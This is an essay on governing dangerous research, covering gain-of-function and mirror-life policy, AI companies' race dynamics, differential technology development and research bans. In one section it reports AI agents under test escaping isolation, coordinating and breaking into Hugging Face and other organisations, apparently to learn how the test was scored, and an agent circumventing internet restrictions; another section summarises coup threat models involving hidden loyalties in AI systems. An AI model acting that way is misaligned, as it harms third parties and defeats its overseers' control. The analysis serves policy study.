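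The warning carried some risk because it publicized a possible weapon. The scientists judged that publicity would do more good than harm while nobody could build one. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should be off limits, since some of the parts needed for a mirror cell are useful in their own right. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), no government has yet passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is needed now. But in July 2026 the United States stopped funding mirror-life research as part of a much wider policy.

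### American policy since 2025

The US government ended its 2014 moratorium in 2017 and went back to deciding case by case. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It also gave the White House 120 days to replace the existing rules, but the replacement took more than a year. The NIH quickly stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网.

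The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) concludes that the potential benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do it anywhere. The director of the NIH called this the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The ban covers seven kinds of work, including experiments that make a pathogen more contagious or help it evade the immune system. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and says that it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, attempts to revive the 1918 flu virus and, in a footnote, mirror organisms.

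Earlier rules mostly applied to a list of pathogens, but the new policy applies to any biological agent if the experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that universities must check all their federally funded life science research against the definition. An independent body will review projects that might meet it, and those that pass can still receive money. Anyone who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

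A broad definition covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but scientists have to guess what it includes. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could prove too strict or too lax. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to scare people away from infectious disease research altogether. The suspension of tuberculosis projects supports her concern about the policy's reach, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

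The dispute between Fouchier and his critics shows how hard the definition will be to apply. A reviewer who accepted Fouchier's estimate would see no significant danger in his experiments, while one who accepted Lipsitch and Inglesby's would ban them. The independent body may be less biased than the scientists who want to do the work, but it has no better accident data. The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance.

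Its authority also covers only federally funded research. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the policy says that a new law would be needed to cover all American research, including privately funded work. Researchers abroad can seek funding elsewhere. Fouchier's funding, for example, came from the European Union as well as the NIH. The NIH could have denied funding to both 2011 experiments, but it could not have stopped a determined team with another sponsor.

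The NIH wants to replace the safety guidelines it adopted in the 1970s for recombinant DNA research. Its draft policy, *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026), would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Better rules for ordinary laboratory safety could lower the risk of accidents even where scientists disagree about which experiments to ban.

### Why AI companies build what they fear

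Several founders of AI companies have described their own product as a threat to humanity. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%. *Making Sense of the Death Race* collects these remarks and notes that bridge engineers, by comparison, aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

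OpenAI's charter (2018) argues that a company must be at the forefront of AI to influence how it affects society, and that campaigning for safety would not be enough. In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a careful rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building human-level AI first. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) adds that releasing gradually stronger systems gives people time to adapt, which a single sudden leap would not.

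Anthropic gave a different reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers need access to those systems to study them, and the surest way to get it is to build them. Anthropic admitted that this could speed up the race. It said it finished its first Claude model in spring 2022 but held back its release until competitors had nearly caught up.

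The argument resembles the case for the H5N1 experiments, since in both fields researchers create the danger to study it. But unlike Fouchier, who didn't need to sell his virus, an AI company has to attract customers and investors to afford its next model, and every successful product gives its rivals a reason to spend more.

The AI companies also rely on the claim that someone less careful would otherwise win. *Making Sense of the Death Race* says that employees now often name China as that rival, although they did not give this reason when OpenAI began. The fear of China may be justified, but the change suggests that it did not lead the founders to start OpenAI.

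### Whether alignment research adds to the danger

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Nielsen argues that much of it brings catastrophe closer, though it might seem plainly protective. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that very advanced AI would give its users, including the knowledge to make a weapon that could end civilisation. He also thinks public debate pays too much attention to machines that escape human control.

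A well-aligned system might refuse to help with such a weapon, but Nielsen doubts that refusals will last. A system with a deep understanding of nature is useful because it can discover new truths, and some dangerous truths are closely related to helpful ones. Armies and some open-source developers will want systems without restrictions. Removing restrictions can also be cheap. Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars altering a public language model to be much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

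Alignment makes AI easier to sell, because customers will pay for an assistant that follows instructions. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to fund this kind of safety, and the profits pay for stronger systems. Defences against new weapons earn little money, and Nielsen expects them to fall behind. One of the best-known alignment techniques supports his argument. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop a way to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly for safety, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

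Nielsen agrees that alignment lowers the risk of losing control, so his conclusion depends on how the two effects compare. Suppose that without it, advanced AI would have a 10% chance of escaping human control and, separately, a 5% chance of giving someone the means to end civilisation. The total risk is

1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%

If alignment research halves the first risk but doubles the second by speeding up AI, the total stays at 14.5%. If it triples the second, the total rises to 19%. Nobody knows the real figures, and someone who thinks loss of control is by far the larger danger can accept Nielsen's reasoning and still favour the research.

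Companies could answer that controllable AI will help defenders too. Nielsen thinks the best objection to his view combines this point with police work and controls on laboratory equipment. He replies that institutions adapt well to gradual change but badly to sudden leaps. The atomic bomb was one such leap, and Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives, had assured President Truman that it would never go off. OpenAI's policy of gradual release is meant to prevent such surprises, but it works only if people have time to respond to each system before the next one arrives.

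### What the companies did in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it rewrote the policy containing that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has some logic, because a pause by one company does less good when another is about to reach the same point. But the company's restraint now depends on its rivals' progress, which makes a pause less likely in a close race, when restraint matters most.

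In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

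The test was meant to measure a danger, so the incident is the closest AI has come to an escape from a virology laboratory. It also exposed a weakness like the one Lipsitch and Inglesby found in Fouchier's calculation, because containment and quarantine work only when someone notices a failure. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it. Anthropic announced similar accidents on 30 July, saying that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly set-up tests, some as early as April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, 2026).

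These accidents partly support the companies' case for studying powerful systems, because investigators learned from them how large groups of agents behave. But the people at Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

The companies also showed that they can stop without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused more work after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped a planned October release. However, these pauses came after failures, whereas the biologists gave up mirror life before anyone had built it.

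Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable agreement with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors.

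Six signatures covered most of the leading American developers, which would be impossible in a field with thousands of laboratories. But these companies have far more money and political influence than 14 groups of flu researchers, and they are competing for an enormous market. Having few developers also doesn't protect against models already released to the public, which anyone can download and alter. Nielsen quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, as saying it might be sensible to stop developing such systems. Unlike the mirror-life researchers, Hinton could not persuade the rest of his field to stop.

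### A few people with an army of machines

Concentration creates its own danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press. If AI systems did these jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

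They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone inside an AI company might give its systems a hidden loyalty that would remain when governments and armies began to use them. A few people might keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who tried to stop them. In all of these cases, a system can be perfectly aligned with its owner's wishes, so better alignment alone would not prevent a coup and could make one easier.

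The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most of the people a government relies on, and on officials letting it do so. Armies may be slow to give AI control of their weapons, and rival companies or branches of government may have AI systems of their own. A coup would count as an existential catastrophe only if it were nearly impossible to reverse. Past dictatorships ended partly because dictators died or their supporters turned against them, and a ruler who relied on machines instead of people would have less to fear from disloyalty.

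Davidson and his colleagues want companies to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and to share the most powerful abilities among several institutions that can watch one another. Giving courts, legislatures and independent auditors access to the best models would make it harder for any one group to take over. This seems to conflict with keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists, but it would add relatively few possible attackers.

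## Choosing which research to speed up and which to hold back

Governments can ban a few experiments that look too dangerous to do anywhere, such as building mirror bacteria. Most research is harder to judge, and people may invent many dangerous technologies whatever governments do. Funders could still try to make sure that protective technologies arrive first.

### Changing the order of inventions

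In 2002 Bostrom called this approach "differential technological development". He doubted that any ban on a profitable technology could be fully enforced, and a single violation might be fatal if the technology were a self-replicating machine. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. In biology he wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He considered research neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country does it and gains a lead over its enemies.

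*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea for governments and research funders. It suggests delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it, including safer substitutes. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, a co-author, describes three kinds of protection in a later chapter (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*). Safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, as when American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks in the 1960s. Defensive technology limits the harm without changing its source, as seat belts do. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

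An invention protects people only if they use it. The US military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, took years to install them properly and may have set some of the codes to all zeros.

Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that European sailors brought to the Americas.

### Five years early or five years late

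Suppose that cheap pathogen engineering, once it arrives, creates a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that ends civilisation, until other defences end the danger thirty years later. A system that looks for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage and hospital samples would let doctors stop four out of five such pandemics, cutting the risk to 0.2% a year. The system takes five years to install around the world and gives no protection until then. If it is in place when cheap engineering arrives, the total risk over the thirty years is about 6%. If installation starts only when cheap engineering arrives, the total is about 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the order can matter.

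| When researchers invent the detection system | Years of danger without it | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five years before cheap engineering | 0 | 5.8% |
| In the same year | 5 | 9.5% |
| Five years after | 10 | 13.1% |

People make the same discoveries in every row of the table. They could move up a row by speeding up detection or delaying engineering. Bringing both forward by ten years would not change the risk, because the gap between them would stay the same.

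The example assumes that governments respond when the system raises an alarm, and that the danger eventually ends. If the danger never ended, the order would affect only how soon a catastrophe came.

It also assumes that protection does not change anyone's behaviour. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, warns that a country with better bunkers might start more wars, or frighten its enemies into attacking first. Disease detection seems less provocative, especially if every country shares it.

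### Von Neumann's lions and lambs

Nearly half a century before Bostrom's proposal, von Neumann's *Can we survive technology?* (1955) argued that nobody could sort technology in this way. In a passage that Clancy quotes, von Neumann says that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought the sciences behind them were so entangled that, in the long run, suppressing one dangerous technology would require ending all technological progress.

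Von Neumann's evidence came from military secrecy. Governments had tried hard to keep secret science apart from open science, and he thought they succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade. He also thought that more useful techniques could destabilise the world more, because the danger came from technological power itself (*Can We Survive Technology*, a wiki article on the essay). The only safeguard he saw was a long series of small, correct decisions, according to the extract in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*.

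Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world. In the example above, five years lowers the risk from 9.5% to 5.8%. Von Neumann himself feared that even a minor advance in nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone had time to devise a countermeasure, which is a reason to develop countermeasures early.

His objection is stronger when the same research brings both technologies forward. Cheaper gene sequencing, for instance, helps people both detect and engineer viruses. Suppose both technologies would have arrived in the same year, but a grant brings detection forward by five years and engineering by four. Defenders then get only a one-year head start, and the risk falls from 9.5% to 8.8%.

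Protective technologies differ in how closely they are tied to dangerous ones. An attacker would learn almost nothing from ultraviolet lamps put in schools to kill airborne germs. Quantum computers may one day break most of today's codes, and mathematicians have developed encryption meant to withstand them without having to build a computer that powerful. But it may be impossible to test a vaccine against an engineered virus until somebody has made the virus.

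### What reviewers can foresee

Basic research is the hardest to sort. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military value. Military censors let him publish it, even though their job was to spot military uses and they had good reason to be cautious. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design a stealth bomber.

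Even the helpful uses of basic research are hard to predict. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues traced company patents back to NIH grants and found that about half concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for.

The dangers of a specific experiment are easier to foresee than those of a whole field. Sandberg thinks people can foresee a danger when it comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps or when it spreads slowly. Physicists knew before anyone built an atomic bomb that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. The danger of an experiment that aims to make a deadly virus more contagious is also foreseeable, because it comes from the experiment's goal.

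Experts can still disagree about what to do with the results. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended leaving key details out of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers on bird flu. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions and new information, they supported publishing both in full, although six of the eighteen voters opposed publishing Fouchier's. Nobody can say which recommendation was right, since no one is known to have misused the papers. Misuse is so rare that nobody has a good measure of how often reviewers predict it correctly.

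People can see what a finished product does but may still disagree about whether it protects anyone. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. It looked defensive, but a country that felt safe behind it might have been more willing to strike first. Vaccines are usually protective, but an attacker could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease.

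In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance and the early development of superintelligent AI among the technologies worth promoting to reduce risk. Nielsen suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence that way, though he finds it plausible that such systems will prove essential for defence. He expects surveillance to increase risk unless people design it very carefully. He wants independent reviewers to regularly reassess which technologies are labelled as reducing risk.

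Reviewers do better when they check only the most worrying projects. Suppose 10 projects out of 10,000 are dangerous, and reviewers recognise 90% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If they check every project, they will flag about 500 harmless ones to catch nine dangerous ones. If they check only the 100 most worrying projects, and these include eight of the dangerous ones, they will catch about seven and wrongly flag about five. They will miss the two dangerous projects not on the list, but they will interrupt far fewer useful projects.

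Waiting until a technology is obviously dangerous makes it harder to redirect. When it is new, people can change its course easily but know little about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, companies and customers depend on it. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. But an earlier version of Sandbrink and colleagues' paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), argues that protective technologies can still help after a harmful one has spread widely.

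### Four policies

People who accept that prediction is difficult still disagree about what to do. The table sets out what each of four policies assumes.

| Policy | What people must be able to predict | What it assumes about rivals | What governments must enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed up everything and regulate use | Very little before a product exists | They would make the discoveries anyway | Laws that stop misuse before it does irreversible harm |
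| Favour defence | Which technologies protect more than they threaten | They can copy the defences without endangering others | Very little |
| Restrict a short list of experiments | Which experiments are dangerous before anyone does them | Few of them want to do the work | Rules for a small number of laboratories |
| Slow whole fields | Which fields are dangerous overall | The leading ones will slow down too | Limits on money, equipment or computing power in several countries |

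Speeding up all research and regulating how its results are used lets regulators judge products they can observe. This worked fairly well for cars, because engineers could study crashes and then add seat belts, airbags and crumple zones. The approach suits technologies that spread gradually and do limited harm at first, but it would fail against a virus that could end civilisation the first time someone released it.

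Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, advocates **favouring defence**. In a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", he called this "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration. He wants people to speed up work on cleaner indoor air, secure software and other protections that do not depend on trusting a powerful central authority. He would therefore be wary of the surveillance that Bostrom once recommended.

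As Sandberg points out, this policy turns the unilateralist's curse into an advantage, because one funder is enough to start a good project. If each of ten funders has a 30% chance of recognising a valuable defence, the chance that at least one pays for it is 97%. But if a weapon is so easy to make and so destructive that no affordable defence exists, faster work on defence will not help. In 2025 Buterin suggested going further with AI by making people legally liable for the harm it does and, if that proved insufficient, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two.

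Sandberg concludes from a survey of past bans that **restricting a short list of experiments** has worked best when the equipment is large and easy to see, few people want the technology, or one authority makes the decision. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Most countries banned human cloning easily because hardly anyone wanted it. Bans on file sharing and recreational drugs did much worse because many people wanted the files or drugs and could supply them from small, hidden places. A cheap method for engineering viruses would also be easy to hide, although far fewer people would want to misuse it.

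None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. Nielsen thinks imperfect bans are still worth having, just as a lock on a front door is useful even though a determined burglar can break it. A ban that only delayed cheap pathogen engineering by five years would help in the example above, provided defenders used the time.

**Slowing whole fields** avoids the need to judge each experiment, but it requires rivals to cooperate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligent AI by a year could reduce the total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous transition ahead and safety researchers would have longer to prepare. The essay does not support a delay of centuries, because each extra year of safety research would probably achieve less than the last. Eventually, waiting would add more risk than it removed, since someone might develop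 another dangerous technology in the meantime, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

Sometimes a single supplier makes this kind of slowdown possible. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a competitor might need more than ten years to catch up. Biology has no comparable bottleneck, because thousands of laboratories already own most of the equipment.

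### Money, screening, secrecy and liability

Funders can steer academic research because scientists tend to work on what gets funded. Early public support for solar power helped lower the price of panels, which has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings make a panel almost 90% cheaper. Withholding money is a less reliable way to hold research back. In 1996 the US Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private donors and several states paid for the work instead.

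Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the genomes of dangerous microbes and find out who the customer is. Many of the largest companies have done this voluntarily since 2009. Esvelt and his colleagues tested the system, with the FBI's approval, by ordering pieces of the 1918 flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. The result suggests voluntary screening is a weak barrier. Sandberg thinks companies will need better methods than comparing orders with a list, and desktop machines for making DNA will need their own safeguards.

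Secrecy can work for a while. Since 1952 the US government has had a formal system for issuing orders that keep patents secret when publication could harm national security. These orders have kept inventions out of public view, and they reduced later work on those inventions even after officials lifted the orders. Governments did much worse at controlling encryption in the 1990s, because anyone could copy the software across a border. Both cases fit von Neumann's view that secrecy delays the spread of technology, though the length of the delay varies greatly.

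Liability makes a laboratory or company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to take care and buy insurance. But Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, points out that no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Even in a smaller disaster, a company can lose no more than everything it owns, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent an accident that would kill a billion people than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Liability is still useful if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones.

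### Scientists governing themselves

Sundaram thinks people debating dangerous science focus too much on laws and too little on the habits of scientists. A law can stop a known kind of experiment, but colleagues in the same laboratory are often the first to notice a new kind.

Her best-known example is the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research. As far as anyone knows, every scientist observed it, although no harm had occurred and some had to postpone valuable work. The Asilomar guidelines that followed became the basis for regulation in the United States and elsewhere.

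Asilomar also shows what a profession may overlook when it regulates itself. About 150 molecular biologists attended, along with a few lawyers and one bioethicist. They left biological warfare and human gene therapy off the agenda and treated safety as a technical problem. Some critics suspected that they mainly wanted to avoid stricter rules from outside.

Sundaram found that many community laboratories for amateur biologists interview new members, make them follow a code of ethics and require them to work in pairs or groups. These practices make it harder for members to do something dangerous unnoticed, but they do not affect a person who works alone at home.

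AI researchers have tried something similar. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to describe the possible consequences of their work for society. The requirement may have made some authors think harder, but they were assessing their own papers. Rank can also discourage objections, because a doctoral student who worries about an experiment usually depends on the professor who proposed it for money, equipment and a reference. Sundaram wants universities to support students who raise such concerns.

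Norms work best on people who care what their colleagues think. They could therefore prevent many mistakes by well-meaning scientists, but they would not deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

### How a restriction can backfire

Rules usually slow law-abiding researchers more than criminals. Decades of drug prohibition sharply reduced scientific research on psychedelics, while smugglers and illegal chemists kept innovating. If a rule on virus research delays cheap engineering by one year but the detection system by three, defenders lose two years. In the earlier example, that loss raises the chance of catastrophe from 9.5% to about 11%.

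Restrictions can also weaken protection directly. During the 1990s the United States allowed companies to export many products only with weak encryption. Programmers built the weak versions into software for the web, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use them. Liability has had a similar effect on vaccines. In the 1980s lawsuits drove most American manufacturers of the whooping cough vaccine out of the market, and Congress created a compensation fund in 1986 partly to keep the rest in business.

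Dangerous work can also move to a place with weaker rules, depending on how much people want the results. Stem cell researchers had patients and state governments eager to support them, whereas few sponsors would compete to pay for a mirror bacterium. A government can reduce the problem by agreeing on rules with the countries most likely to attract the work, and by exempting research on vaccines, tests and other countermeasures.

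### What this means for someone funding better science

Clancy considers a philanthropist who wants to improve science in general. Such a funder can most safely assume that more research of any kind will help when the benefits spread across many fields, few of those fields could cause irreversible harm, and someone else already reviews the dangerous experiments. The funder should not rely on better science to offset any added danger, because Clancy estimates that a year of better science would lower the yearly risk only slightly.

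His examples of possible grants differ in how much care they need.

- **Trials of how agencies award grants.** These are low-risk if the agency pays for many kinds of science. They need more scrutiny if the agency mainly funds work on dangerous pathogens.
- **Repeating important experiments.** This usually helps everyone by exposing false results. However, a team that repeats a method for making a virus more contagious could also make the method more reliable.
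- **New kinds of research organisation.** These may escape rules that apply only to federally funded work, so the philanthropist could require them to follow the same rules.
- **Training for research managers.** Some agencies, such as the US military's DARPA, let managers choose which projects to back. The training could teach them to recognise dangerous projects and look for neglected defences.

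Changing how scientists are rewarded may also help protective research more than most other research. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie argues that career incentives in science favor cautious work close to what is already known. Unprecedented disasters are hard to study that way, so he wants incentives to explore more distant ideas. Rewarding bold ideas could also lead to more dangerous experiments, which makes early review more important.

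The philanthropist can fund some fields and leave out others. Suppose a $100 million programme would benefit 100 fields equally, and one of them carries nearly all the danger. Leaving that field out would give up about 1% of the benefits, and the $1 million saved could pay for disease detection or cleaner air.

Choosing which research to speed up is harder with tools that every field uses. Cheaper laboratory robots, or AI systems that plan experiments, would help cancer researchers and vaccine makers, but they would also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Once such a tool is on sale, a funder cannot keep it out of one field. The funder could, however, require the manufacturer to check customers and block dangerous uses as a condition of the grant, and pay for those safeguards before the tool reaches the market.
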